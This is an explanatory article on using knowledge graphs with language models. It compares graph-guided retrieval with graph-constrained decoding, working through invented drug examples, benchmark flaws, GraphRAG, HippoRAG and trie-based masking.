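# Knowledge graphs as a guide to retrieval and as a limit on output: whether the two differ in kind

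## Language models, knowledge graphs and the two places where a graph can act

A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between entities such as people, places or drugs. A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of documents, that writes text one small piece at a time. Its text is fluent but sometimes false, so engineers have looked for ways to tie it to recorded facts that people can check. A knowledge graph can help at two points. In graph-guided retrieval, software follows the graph to find relevant facts and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In graph-constrained generation, software consults the graph while the model is writing and blocks some of the words it could otherwise produce.

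### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The step repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

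P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

No factor in this product measures whether the text is true. A token gets a high probability because similar words followed similar text in training. The function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities also gives every token a probability above zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) starts from the consequence that a model that gives every string some probability will state falsehoods with some probability. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, but a false word can be likely enough to remain.

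A language model's parametric knowledge is what it has stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge has no entries that a person could look up or correct one by one. For example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France appears only as a high probability for "Paris" after certain words.

When this goes wrong, the result is usually called hallucination. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the term for fluent output that is factually incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to its context. Fluency makes the errors hard to catch. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reported an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it gave them false information.

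Language models state some falsehoods because they never properly learned the facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from other facts, and 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one.

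The paper turns this into a lower bound on errors. Any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid when the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. The model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as this classifier mislabels statements on a test made half of valid statements and half of random errors. Birthdays are facts without a pattern, so if 20% of those in the training data occur there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, even if the training text contained no mistakes.

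Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the common tests discourage this, because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a blind guess at a birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than declining to answer.

Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. One is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all replies that were not correct, so when Argon failed to give the right answer, it nearly always declined or answered in part. Models can evidently learn to decline,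 but declining does not supply the missing fact, which is one reason to bring in an outside source.

Language models can answer wrongly even when they know the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues gave models a short biography that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.50% and 37.23% of the time. In many of these cases, the same model got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately. A second set of 500 everyday questions put the decisive information in the prompt itself, and error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In the motivating example, many models recommended walking to a car wash 50 metres away, which leaves the car at home. Retrieval works by putting information in the prompt, so these failures are directly relevant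 to how much it can achieve.

### Facts as a graph

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, one fact in the form (entity, relation, entity). The following small graph is invented, as are the drugs in it:

- (Velorin, interacts_with, Tasmide)
- (Velorin, interacts_with, Brenil)
- (Velorin, treats, gout)
- (Tasmide, belongs_to, class K)
- (Corvane, belongs_to, class K)

A path is a chain of triples in which each triple shares an entity with the one before. For example, Velorin → interacts_with → Tasmide → belongs_to → class K is a path of two steps, or "hops". It supports the statement that Velorin interacts with a drug of class K.

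In the example, Velorin also interacts with Corvane, but nobody has entered that triple. A pharmacist might suspect the interaction because Corvane is in the same class as Tasmide. Another drug, Orlex, does not interact with Velorin. The graph has no triple joining Velorin to either Corvane or Orlex, so a program that uses only the graph cannot tell which of them interacts with Velorin. A triple may be absent because the fact is false or because nobody has entered it.

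Before software can use the graph, it has to match the names in a question to the right entities, a step known as entity linking. "Velorin" is easy to link because only one entity has that name. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" is harder. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found this question in a widely used benchmark and point out in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* that the name fits a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a character in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace*, and several athletes. If the software links the name to the wrong George Wilson, every fact it then collects may be accurate but about the wrong person.

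Two standards for judging an answer follow from all this. A statement is faithful if it matches the graph, whether or not the graph is right or the statement answers the question. It is correct if it is true in the world and answers the question asked. Replies to the question "Which drugs interact with Velorin?" can meet either standard without the other:

| Reply | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|
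| Tasmide interacts with Velorin | Yes | Yes |
| Corvane interacts with Velorin | No | Yes |
| Velorin treats gout | Yes | No (true, but answers a different question) |
| Orlex interacts with Velorin | No | No |

An answer can also be faithful to a graph but wrong because the graph is out of date. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark question about who is president of Peru "now", for which the listed answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. That answer would be faithful to a graph last updated during his term, but it would be wrong today.

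The opposite case also occurs in experiments. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write out a path before answering where the American footballer JaMarcus Russell is from. With no constraint on its output, the model wrote a path that wrongly gave his birthplace as Tampa, then gave the correct answer, "Mobile, Alabama", which did not follow from the path.

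Kalai and colleagues separate errors that contradict the user's prompt from errors that contradict the training data or external reality. Luo and colleagues define "zero hallucination" more narrowly: every reasoning path the model generates exists in the graph. Paths that meet this definition are faithful to the graph, but they are only as accurate as the graph itself.

### Before the model reads and while it writes

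Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding relevant material and adding it to the prompt before the model answers. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 for a system that combined the knowledge in a model's parameters with an external store that software searched for each question. Usually, software splits documents into passages and converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then copies the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's into the prompt. The store's owner can update it without retraining the model, and readers can check the sources. But errors persist because the model still writes by predicting the next likely word, according to *New sources of inaccuracy*, an analysis in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*.

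Graph-guided retrieval is RAG in which the structure of a knowledge graph decides what the software finds and shows to the model. Suppose that a model with no outside help has written "Velorin interacts with", and that its probabilities for the next word are 0.40 for Tasmide, 0.20 for Brenil, 0.15 for Corvane, 0.10 for Orlex and 0.15 for everything else. (The numbers are invented, and each drug name counts as one token for simplicity.) A random draw would produce the false answer, Orlex, one time in ten. With graph-guided retrieval, software links "Velorin" to its entity, collects the three triples that start there and copies them into the prompt. The model now computes

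P(next token | question, retrieved triples, text so far).

The triples are extra text in the model's prompt. They will probably make Tasmide and Brenil more likely and Corvane less likely, though the model can still write Corvane if its parametric knowledge favours the name strongly enough. The probability of Orlex might fall to 0.01, but the size of the drop depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, and the method does not set it to zero.

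In graph-constrained generation, the model computes probabilities for the candidates, and software outside the model checks them against the graph before one is drawn. The software sets the probability of any forbidden candidate to zero. If the rule permits only drugs linked to Velorin by an interacts_with triple, Orlex cannot appear, however probable the model made it. Corvane cannot appear either, although a doctor would want to know about it.

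Restriction and guidance differ in what an engineer can promise in advance, though on ordinary questions the difference can look like one of degree. Retrieval lowers Orlex from 0.10 to 0.01, restriction lowers it to zero, and a better model might close most of the remaining gap. The zero follows from the rule and the graph, so it holds for any model to which the software applies them. The 0.01 depends on the particular model and prompt, and someone has to measure it again when either changes. Both methods rely on the same store of facts, and neither can supply the Corvane triple that is missing from it.

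### The benchmarks and their measures

Much of the evidence on both methods comes from two sets of questions, WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). Both are built on Freebase, a general-purpose knowledge graph that went offline in 2016.

WebQSP is based on an earlier question set, WebQuestions, which contains 5,810 questions collected from Google's search suggestions and answered by paid online workers. According to *A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020), 84% of those questions are simple. WebQSP omits ambiguous or unclear questions and pairs the remaining 4,737 with queries in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs.

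Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, built CWQ by making those queries harder. For example, they took a query for films starring Robert Pattinson and added the condition that Erwin Stoff produced the film. A program turned each new query into a clumsy English question, which a paid worker then rewrote. Of the 34,689 resulting questions, 45% combine conditions in this way and another 45% chain one fact to the next, such as finding where a river ends when given only its source. The rest require a comparison or a superlative, such as finding the most recently founded school that Ernest Rutherford attended. According to *Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (2024), some questions need as many as four hops.

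Researchers rarely search all of Freebase for these tests. Luo and colleagues, following earlier work, kept only the triples within a few hops of the entities in the questions. That left about 2.6 million entities and 8.3 million triples.

Their two measures are the usual ones. Hit asks whether at least one correct answer appears among the system's predictions. F1 also takes account of how complete and how clean the list is. It combines precision P, the share of the predictions that are right, with recall R, the share of the right answers that the system found:

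F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the answer key for Velorin lists Tasmide, Brenil and Corvane. A system that replies "Tasmide and Orlex" scores a full Hit, although Orlex is wrong. Its precision is 1/2 and its recall 1/3, so its F1 is 0.4. A reply of "Tasmide and Brenil" also scores a full Hit, but its F1 is 0.8.

Neither measure depends on how the system reached its answer. When Luo and colleagues removed the graph constraint from their system, its Hit score on CWQ barely changed, but only 48.1% of its correct answers came with a path that existed in the graph.

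Scores also depend on where the answer key comes from. Talmor and Berant computed the CWQ answers by running their queries on Freebase, so the key is limited to what Freebase contained. A key made this way from the Velorin graph would list only Tasmide and Brenil. The incomplete reply "Tasmide and Brenil" would then get a perfect F1, and a system that correctly added Corvane would drop to 0.8. Benchmarks of this kind give higher scores to systems that stay close to the graph, and on the original graph they seldom reveal the errors that a missing triple causes.

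The answer keys also contain more ordinary errors. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 WebQSP examples by hand and judged 52% of them factually correct; for 300 CWQ examples, it was 49.33%. For a WebQSP question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis, the listed answer is 2005. Exact-match scoring adds errors, because it marks "Australian dollar" wrong when the key is "AUD". Around 30 papers on graph-based retrieval used one or both datasets between 2023 and 2025. A lead of a point or two in their results is weak evidence that one method gives true answers more often than another.

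## How a knowledge graph guides retrieval

Freebase, the graph behind both benchmarks, holds around 126 million triples, far more than a prompt has room for. Graph-guided retrieval has to pick out the few that bear on a question. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, split the probability of an answer into two factors, one for picking the evidence and one for using it. They write the formula as a sum over search plans. Over the paths that such plans return, it becomes

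P(a | q, G) = Σ_w P(a | q, w) × P(w | q, G)

Let q be the question, a an answer, G the graph, and w a path, or a bundle of paths, that could enter the prompt. P(w | q, G) is the probability that the system selects w, and P(a | q, w) is the probability that the model answers a after reading it. Retrieval improves P(w | q, G) by making the needed facts more likely to reach the prompt. How well the model uses those facts is reflected separately in P(a | q, w).

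Suppose someone asks a weak model which drug interacts with Velorin. (All the numbers here are invented.) Without retrieval, the model's most probable answer is Orlex, which is wrong and has a probability of 0.5. With the two interacts_with triples in the prompt, that probability drops to 0.02. Suppose also the software finds those triples nine times in ten, and otherwise returns only the triple about gout, which doesn't change the model's probabilities. The overall probability of Orlex is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068.

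| Answer | No retrieval | Triples in the prompt | Search that works nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmide | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.570 |
| Brenil | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.325 |
| Orlex | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.068 |
| Others | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.037 |

Failed searches account for 0.050 of the remaining 0.068. A perfect search would remove that part and leave Orlex at 0.02, because the model assigns it that probability even when the search retrieves the right triples.

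### Four ways to select the evidence

Microsoft's GraphRAG (a name also used for graph-based retrieval in general) uses a graph to organise summaries. Edge, Trinh and colleagues designed it for questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are (*From Local to Global*, 2024). Ordinary passage search does badly on these because no handful of passages contains the answer. GraphRAG builds its own graph by having a language model read the documents in chunks and list the entities and relationships in each, with a short description of every one. Software merges entries that have the same name, then runs the Leiden algorithm, which divides the network into closely linked groups, or communities, and keeps dividing those until they split no further. The language model writes a report on each community, using the reports on small communities to write those on larger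 ones.

All of this happens before a question arrives. When one does, software shuffles the reports from one level of the hierarchy and divides them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. Software discards the answers rated 0 and adds the rest to a final prompt, highest-rated first, until the prompt is full. The evidence w is therefore a set of summaries, and the graph determines which facts the model summarises together.

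HippoRAG uses a graph to find passages. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of looking for a Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's disease when no single passage mentions both. A language model first extracts triples from every passage, and software adds links between phrases with nearly the same meaning. Given a question, the model picks out "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's", and software matches each to the most similar node in the graph, then runs personalised PageRank. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes a node's score as the long-run probability of finding that node on a random walk that regularly restarts from a chosen node. HippoRAG restarts the walk from the question's entities with probability 0.5 at each step, so the node for a professor linked to both receives score from both.

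On the Velorin graph, if the walk can follow each triple in either direction, the score of a node v is

score(v) = 0.5 × start(v) + 0.5 × Σ_u score(u) / links(u)

where start(v) is 1 for Velorin and 0 for every other node, the sum runs over the neighbours u of v, and links(u) is the number of links that u has. Solving this gives Velorin 0.634, Tasmide 0.114, Brenil 0.106, gout 0.106, class K 0.033 and Corvane 0.008. Gout scores as much as Brenil because the walk takes no account of relation names. Corvane gets a small score by way of class K, although no triple joins it to Velorin. Finally, the software scores each passage by adding up the scores of the phrases that occur in it, and puts the best passages in the prompt. The model reads the original text and never has to interpret the graph.

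Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) plans the search before running it. Asked which class of drug interacts with Velorin, a model writes the sequence of relations interacts_with → belongs_to, which names no entities. Software then starts at Velorin and collects every path in the graph that fits the sequence. Here the only one is Velorin → Tasmide → class K, because the graph gives no class for Brenil. The model then reads the paths and answers. Relations change less often than entities do, so the same plan will still work after someone adds a new drug.

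An untrained model does not know which relation names a graph contains, so Luo and colleagues train one on questions with known answers. For each question, software finds the shortest paths in the graph between the entity in the question and the answer. Training then lowers

L = −(1/|Z\*|) × Σ_z log P(z | q)

where Z\* is the set of relation sequences along those shortest paths and z is one of them. The loss falls as the model gives these sequences more probability. The same model also learns to answer from the paths it receives, so RoG's training works on both factors of the formula. The answering step is there because some retrieved paths are irrelevant, and a simple vote among their end points would count those too.

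Think-on-Graph (ToG), introduced in *Think-on-Graph* (2023), chooses its path one hop at a time instead of planning it in advance. Software lists the relations attached to the current entity, and the model keeps the few that look most useful for the question. Software then lists the entities these relations lead to, and the model chooses again. From Velorin, it might keep interacts_with, drop treats, and move on to Tasmide and Brenil. After each round the model evaluates whether it has enough to answer, as *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) describes, and if it does not, the search goes one hop further. At the depth limit ToG can fall back on the model's parametric knowledge, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026). ToG can adapt its search to what it finds, but it needs several model calls per hop.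 Dropping a useful relation or entity early also cuts off everything beyond it, so if the model drops Tasmide, the search cannot reach class K.

### When graphs beat plain text retrieval

The gains depend heavily on the questions. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG on 1,000 questions from each of three sets meant to require facts from several passages, and measured the share of needed passages that appeared in the top five results. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HippoRAG found 89.1% of them, against 68.2% for ColBERTv2, a strong text retriever. The researchers attribute this large gain partly to the set's focus on named entities. On MuSiQue the lead was small, 51.9% to 49.2%, and on HotpotQA HippoRAG was slightly behind, 77.7% to 79.3%. HotpotQA requires less joining of facts than it appears to, since one step of reasoning is enough for nearly 61% of its supposedly multi-step questions,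 according to a finding cited in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025).

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest comparison under common conditions in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. They gave every method the same documents, chunk size and answering model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the answers against known ones. Plain RAG did best on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough to answer a question, with an F1 of 64.8 against 61.0 for HippoRAG 2, the successor to HippoRAG. This result conflicts with *From RAG to Memory* (2025), which introduced HippoRAG 2 and reported gains over standard RAG on factual questions too.

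The order changed on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each type of question. "Unanswerable" questions are ones the articles contain too little information to answer, so the correct reply is to say so. "Triples only" means that the prompt contained extracted triples and no source text. The local version of GraphRAG retrieves the neighbourhood of the question's entities along with low-level reports, and the global version retrieves high-level reports.

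| Method | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 55.8 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 | 41.2 |
| GraphRAG, local | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 | 69.0 |
| GraphRAG, global | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 91.5 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 | 70.3 |

The graph methods that supply text or summaries do clearly better on questions about time, and better by a smaller margin on comparisons. They do worse on unanswerable questions, and global GraphRAG does much worse.

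Part of GraphRAG's lead comes from the amount of text it puts in the prompt. Local GraphRAG used 9,770 tokens on average, compared with 3,631 for plain RAG. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B answering, Han and colleagues measured 71.2% for GraphRAG and 65.8% for plain RAG. When they let plain RAG retrieve enough extra passages to match the length, its score rose to 71.0%. This removed almost all of GraphRAG's overall advantage, but it kept a lead of about five points on temporal questions, and they conclude that length does not explain everything. A better graph helped in some conditions. When the stronger GPT-4o extracted the graph instead of GPT-4o-mini, the 70B model's score rose to 75.1%, while the 8B model's stayed about the same.

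Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, suspected that existing tests were too easy to show what graphs can do. They wrote questions at four levels of difficulty about medical guidelines, which are tightly organised, and novels from before the 20th century, which are not. On simple facts from the novels, plain RAG with passage re-ranking scored 60.9% and HippoRAG 2 scored 60.1%. On questions that link facts across a novel, HippoRAG 2 led 53.4% to 42.9%. On the same kind of question about the medical guidelines, its lead was only about three points, 62.0% to 58.6%, even though guidelines seem ideal for a graph. Microsoft's GraphRAG was less accurate than plain RAG on all four kinds of medical task.

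A study at Health Canada and the University of Ottawa had a similar result. In *Enhancing Scientific Literature Chatbots with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Ghanadian, Kamali and Tekieh (2026) compared text retrieval, graph retrieval and a hybrid on research papers about pesticides. They scored each method on how far its answers were based on the material it retrieved. On the larger collection, text retrieval scored 0.830, the graph 0.761 and the hybrid 0.834. They recommend the hybrid, but its lead of 0.004 over text retrieval is tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 0.12.

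Han and colleagues give a better reason to combine GraphRAG with plain RAG. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of the questions were answered correctly only by GraphRAG, and another 11.6% only by plain RAG. Giving the 70B model both sets of evidence improved on the best single method by 6.4%. But indexing the articles took 5,560 seconds for GraphRAG, compared with 135 seconds for plain RAG.

### Early gains without an answer key

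Much of the early enthusiasm for GraphRAG came from tests in which one language model judged the output of another. Edge and colleagues had a model write 125 broad questions about each of two collections, podcast transcripts and news articles. Such questions have no single right answer, so a second model compared pairs of answers and picked the more comprehensive or the more diverse, without checking whether they were true. It judged GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive than plain RAG's in 72% to 83% of comparisons.

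Edge and colleagues also tested a version with no graph, in which the model read all the source text in batches and combined partial answers. Even with the better levels of summary, GraphRAG won only 57% of comparisons against that version on the podcasts and 64% on the news. When they counted the factual claims in each answer, they found no significant difference between the two. On the news articles, answers contained an average of 32 to 34 claims with GraphRAG, 33 with the graph-free version, and 25 with plain RAG. Most of the gain over plain RAG seems to have come from covering the whole collection, which a system can do without a graph. The graph did save tokens, since the highest-level summaries took over 97% fewer than the source text.

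Later work found that the judging was unreliable. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o compare plain RAG with local GraphRAG on summaries of meetings. GraphRAG won 97% of the comparisons on comprehensiveness with the two answers in one order, and 12% with the order reversed. The newer GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order but still affected by it. With the orders averaged, GPT-5.4 preferred global GraphRAG to plain RAG on comprehensiveness only 3% of the time. The meeting questions ask about particular people and events, which suits plain RAG, so this does not overturn the result on broad questions. It does show that a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the judging procedure.

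Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested the procedure on LightRAG, a system that retrieves entities and relations matching the question's keywords, along with their immediate neighbours. They had it answer the same questions twice and asked a model to compare the two sets of answers. One set won by 90% to 10% because it was longer and was always presented first. A gap of 25 tokens, in answers of about 200, could shift the win rates by more than 50 points. Some of the questions were also irrelevant, such as one about predicting box office success that the usual way of generating questions produced for a Harry Potter novel.

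Zeng and colleagues then averaged over both orders, matched the lengths of the answers and repeated the comparison many times. LightRAG had beaten plain RAG by 72% to 28% under the old procedure, but plain RAG was slightly ahead under the new one. Another system, FastGraphRAG, still led plain RAG, but by less than ten points. The corrected test removes known biases, but it still uses a model to judge the answers, so it does not establish which ones are correct.

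### Where graph-guided retrieval fails

If a search starts from the wrong entity, making it more thorough will not fix the error. HippoRAG matches each name to the most similar node, even when the right one is missing. If a user asks about a drug called Velorine that is not in the graph, the software may start at Velorin instead. GraphRAG merges entries by name, so it can treat two people with the same name as one. The scores for RoG don't reflect such errors because Luo and colleagues assume, as is usual on these benchmarks, that the entities in the question are already linked correctly.

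Retrieval can fail to put a needed fact in the prompt, often because the fact is missing from the graph. The graphs that Han and colleagues extracted contained only 65.8% of the answer entities for HotpotQA and 65.5% for Natural Questions. Plain RAG retrieved text containing the answer for 88.6% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 39.2% for a search that returned only triples. Facts in the graph can also be lost during selection. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with GNN-RAG, a system in which a neural network looks for likely answers in the graph and passes the paths that lead to them to a language model. Thinning out the graph helped the network find answers but made the language model's replies worse, because it broke some of the paths between question and answer.

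A model's skill at finding facts in a text does not reliably predict what it will do when a fact is missing. Roig tested 33 models on synthetic documents, such as leases, whose contents he fixed in advance. Some that were very good at finding facts in the documents still made up facts that were not there.

Turning text into triples also loses detail. Suppose a paper reports that Velorin interacts with Tasmide in patients with kidney disease. The triple (Velorin, interacts_with, Tasmide) drops the condition, and a model that reads only the triple cannot recover it. Extraction can also add claims that the text doesn't make. In Edge and colleagues' example for GraphRAG, the source text reports that Quantum Systems acquired a chipmaker, NeoChip, in 2016, and that NeoChip's shares have just begun trading. In the extracted relationship, Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until it went public, although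 the text doesn't give a date for the end of its ownership. Keeping the source text alongside the triples helps somewhat. On Natural Questions, it raised the F1 of triple-based retrieval from 34.3 to 50.3, still well below plain RAG's 64.8.

Retrieving more facts brings in more irrelevant ones. On the questions about novels that required linking facts, HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of the needed evidence, compared with 64.5% for plain RAG with re-ranking, but its answers were less accurate (38.5% against 42.9%). Its prompts were about eight times as long as those of basic RAG, and Xiang and colleagues rated their contents much less relevant to the questions. A plausible explanation is that the irrelevant material distracted the model. Distraction may also explain why global GraphRAG did so badly on unanswerable questions, since a prompt full of loosely related summaries makes it easy to write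 something that looks like an answer.

The model may also fail to use a fact it has been given, as in the car wash example of Hu and colleagues. The experiment cannot show whether this or distraction explains HippoRAG's result on the novels. Experiments that change facts in the graph test more directly whether the model uses them. The comparisons above mostly used models from 2024, and stronger models may well make better use of a long or untidy prompt. That would raise P(a | q, w), but it would not fix a search that began at the wrong entity.

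### What an unrestricted answer can do

Graph-guided retrieval lets the model write ordinary prose, so it can explain an interaction, compare two drugs or summarise a collection of podcasts, none of which would fit into a list of triples. The model can also combine different kinds of sources in one answer. For example, Think-on-Graph 2.0 retrieves documents about the entities it reaches in the graph and uses their text to decide which branches to follow. New sources can be added as text in the prompt without changing the model.

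The model can also go beyond the graph. Given the triples that place Tasmide and Corvane in class K, it might add a warning that a doctor should check Corvane too, or it might name Corvane from its parametric knowledge alone. It could name Orlex in the same way, and a reader who did not already know the answer could not tell the good addition from the bad one.

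## How a knowledge graph restricts what a model can write

A model that has read the right triples can still write "Orlex", because software adds each token to the answer without checking it against the graph. In graph-constrained generation, the software checks each token before adding it and rules out any that would make the text depart from the graph. The general technique is called constrained decoding. Programmers mostly use it to make models produce well-formed data files, but it works on any text that a program can check piece by piece.

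### From paths to permitted tokens

The software first collects the paths that start at the question's entities and run for no more than a fixed number of hops. Following triples forwards from Velorin for up to two hops gives four paths:

- Velorin → interacts_with → Tasmide
- Velorin → interacts_with → Brenil
- Velorin → treats → gout
- Velorin → interacts_with → Tasmide → belongs_to → class K

These make up the allowed set, meaning all the outputs that the constraint permits for this question. The software turns each path into a string of tokens and stores the strings in a trie, or prefix tree, in which strings that begin in the same way share a branch until they diverge. Following the branch that matches the text so far leads to the tokens that may come next:

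| Written so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Velorin |
| Velorin | interacts_with, treats |
| Velorin → interacts_with | Tasmide, Brenil |
| Velorin → interacts_with → Tasmide | belongs_to, or the end of the path |
| Velorin → interacts_with → Tasmide → belongs_to | class K |
| Velorin → treats | gout |

The path to Tasmide is complete but is also the start of a longer path, so after "Tasmide" the model may stop or continue. The model can still write "treats" when the question is about interactions, because the search collected everything near Velorin. A designer could collect only interacts_with paths, but would need a way to tell which relations matter for each question.

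Real names usually take several tokens, so a trie also branches inside names. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, give the example of three permitted strings: medical_billing, medical_coding and medical_records. Only "medical" may come first, followed by "_bill", "_cod" or "_rec". After "_bill" the only permitted token is "ing", so the software picks it whatever probability the model gave it. A tokenizer can often split the same name in more than one way, but a trie built from fixed token sequences accepts only one. Xu and Bouyarmane store characters instead and work out in advance which tokens fit at each point.

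### What masking does to the probabilities

Masking sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. Xu and Bouyarmane use essentially the same formula as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*:

P_C(t | q, s) = P(t | q, s) × 1[t ∈ A(s)] / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_{u ∈ A(s)} P(u | q, s)

Here q is the question, s the text so far, t a candidate token and A(s) the set of tokens that the trie permits after s. The term 1[t ∈ A(s)] equals 1 if t is in that set and 0 otherwise. Z(s) is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. In practice, the software usually sets the raw score of each forbidden token to minus infinity before converting the scores to probabilities.

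Take the weak model from the retrieval example, whose most probable answer was Orlex. Once it has written "Velorin → interacts_with", the permitted tokens have a combined probability of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and masking divides by that:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmide | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Brenil | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Orlex | 0.50 | 0 |
| Others | 0.10 | 0 |

Tasmide was three times as probable as Brenil before masking, and masking did not change that ratio. Masking gives the model no new information about the surviving options, so it can't correct a bad ranking of them. When the same model read the retrieved triples, its probabilities for the two became 0.60 and 0.35, which did change the ratio.

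The effect on whole paths is less obvious. Nguyen and colleagues show that masking divides the original probability of a permitted string by the product of the Z values along it. That product varies from string to string. Suppose that after "Velorin" the model gives 0.6 to interacts_with, 0.3 to treats and 0.1 to relations that are not in the trie, and that after "treats" it gives gout 0.9. Suppose also that every path stops after one triple. One could enforce the constraint by letting the model write freely and discarding every path that is not in the graph, or by masking at each step. The results differ:

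| Path from Velorin | Original probability | Write freely, discard failures | Mask each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| interacts_with → Tasmide | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| interacts_with → Brenil | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| treats → gout | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The model assigned Orlex half the probability after interacts_with. Step-by-step masking removes Orlex only after the model has written that relation, so Orlex's share is redistributed to Tasmide and Brenil. In this example the shift makes a correct answer more likely, but with other numbers it could do the same for a wrong one.

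The formula also needs at least one permitted token. If the search finds no paths, Z is zero and the model cannot write anything. If it finds paths but none of them answers the question, the model must still write one of them, unless the designer has added a string such as "no answer in the graph" to the trie.

Looking up the permitted tokens takes little time, even for very long lists. Xu and Bouyarmane prepared a trie of 100,000 strings in 67 milliseconds, and each lookup then took 0.65 microseconds per step. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) reports an overhead of 0.034 milliseconds per step with ten million strings, although its vocabulary had only 2,048 tokens, far fewer than an ordinary language model has. The number of paths is a bigger obstacle. If every entity has 50 links, there are 50 one-hop paths from each entity, 2,500 two-hop paths and 125,000 three-hop paths. Systems therefore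 build a small trie for each question instead of one for the whole graph.

### Graph-constrained Reasoning

Luo and colleagues built Graph-constrained Reasoning (GCR) around a trie of this kind. A breadth-first search collects every path of up to two hops from the question's entities. Software writes each path as a line of text with a marker at each end, converts it to tokens and adds it to the trie. This preparation, including entity linking, took about 0.28 seconds per question. Software can also build the tries for popular entities in advance.

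A small language model then writes a path. Its prompt contains the question and the names of the question's entities, but none of the triples. The mask applies from the marker that opens the path to the marker that closes it. After that the model writes a draft answer in the ordinary way. For a path w and a draft answer a, the formula is

P(a, w | q) = P(a | q, w) × Π_i P(w_i | q, w_1 … w_{i−1}) × C(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1})

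where w_i is the i-th token of the path, and C is 1 if the tokens so far begin some stored path and 0 otherwise. The formula has no Z in it. Ranking paths by these products gives the same order as writing freely and discarding failures, so in the Velorin example gout would come first.

That order matters less than it might because GCR uses beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, and ends up with ten paths and ten draft answers. A larger general-purpose model, either ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, then writes the final answer with no mask. It receives the paths and drafts as text in its prompt, much as it would receive material from the graph in graph-guided retrieval. Liu and colleagues point out that the constraint covers neither the draft answers nor the final one. The final answer could therefore name Orlex, even though GCR could never write a path from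 Velorin to Orlex.

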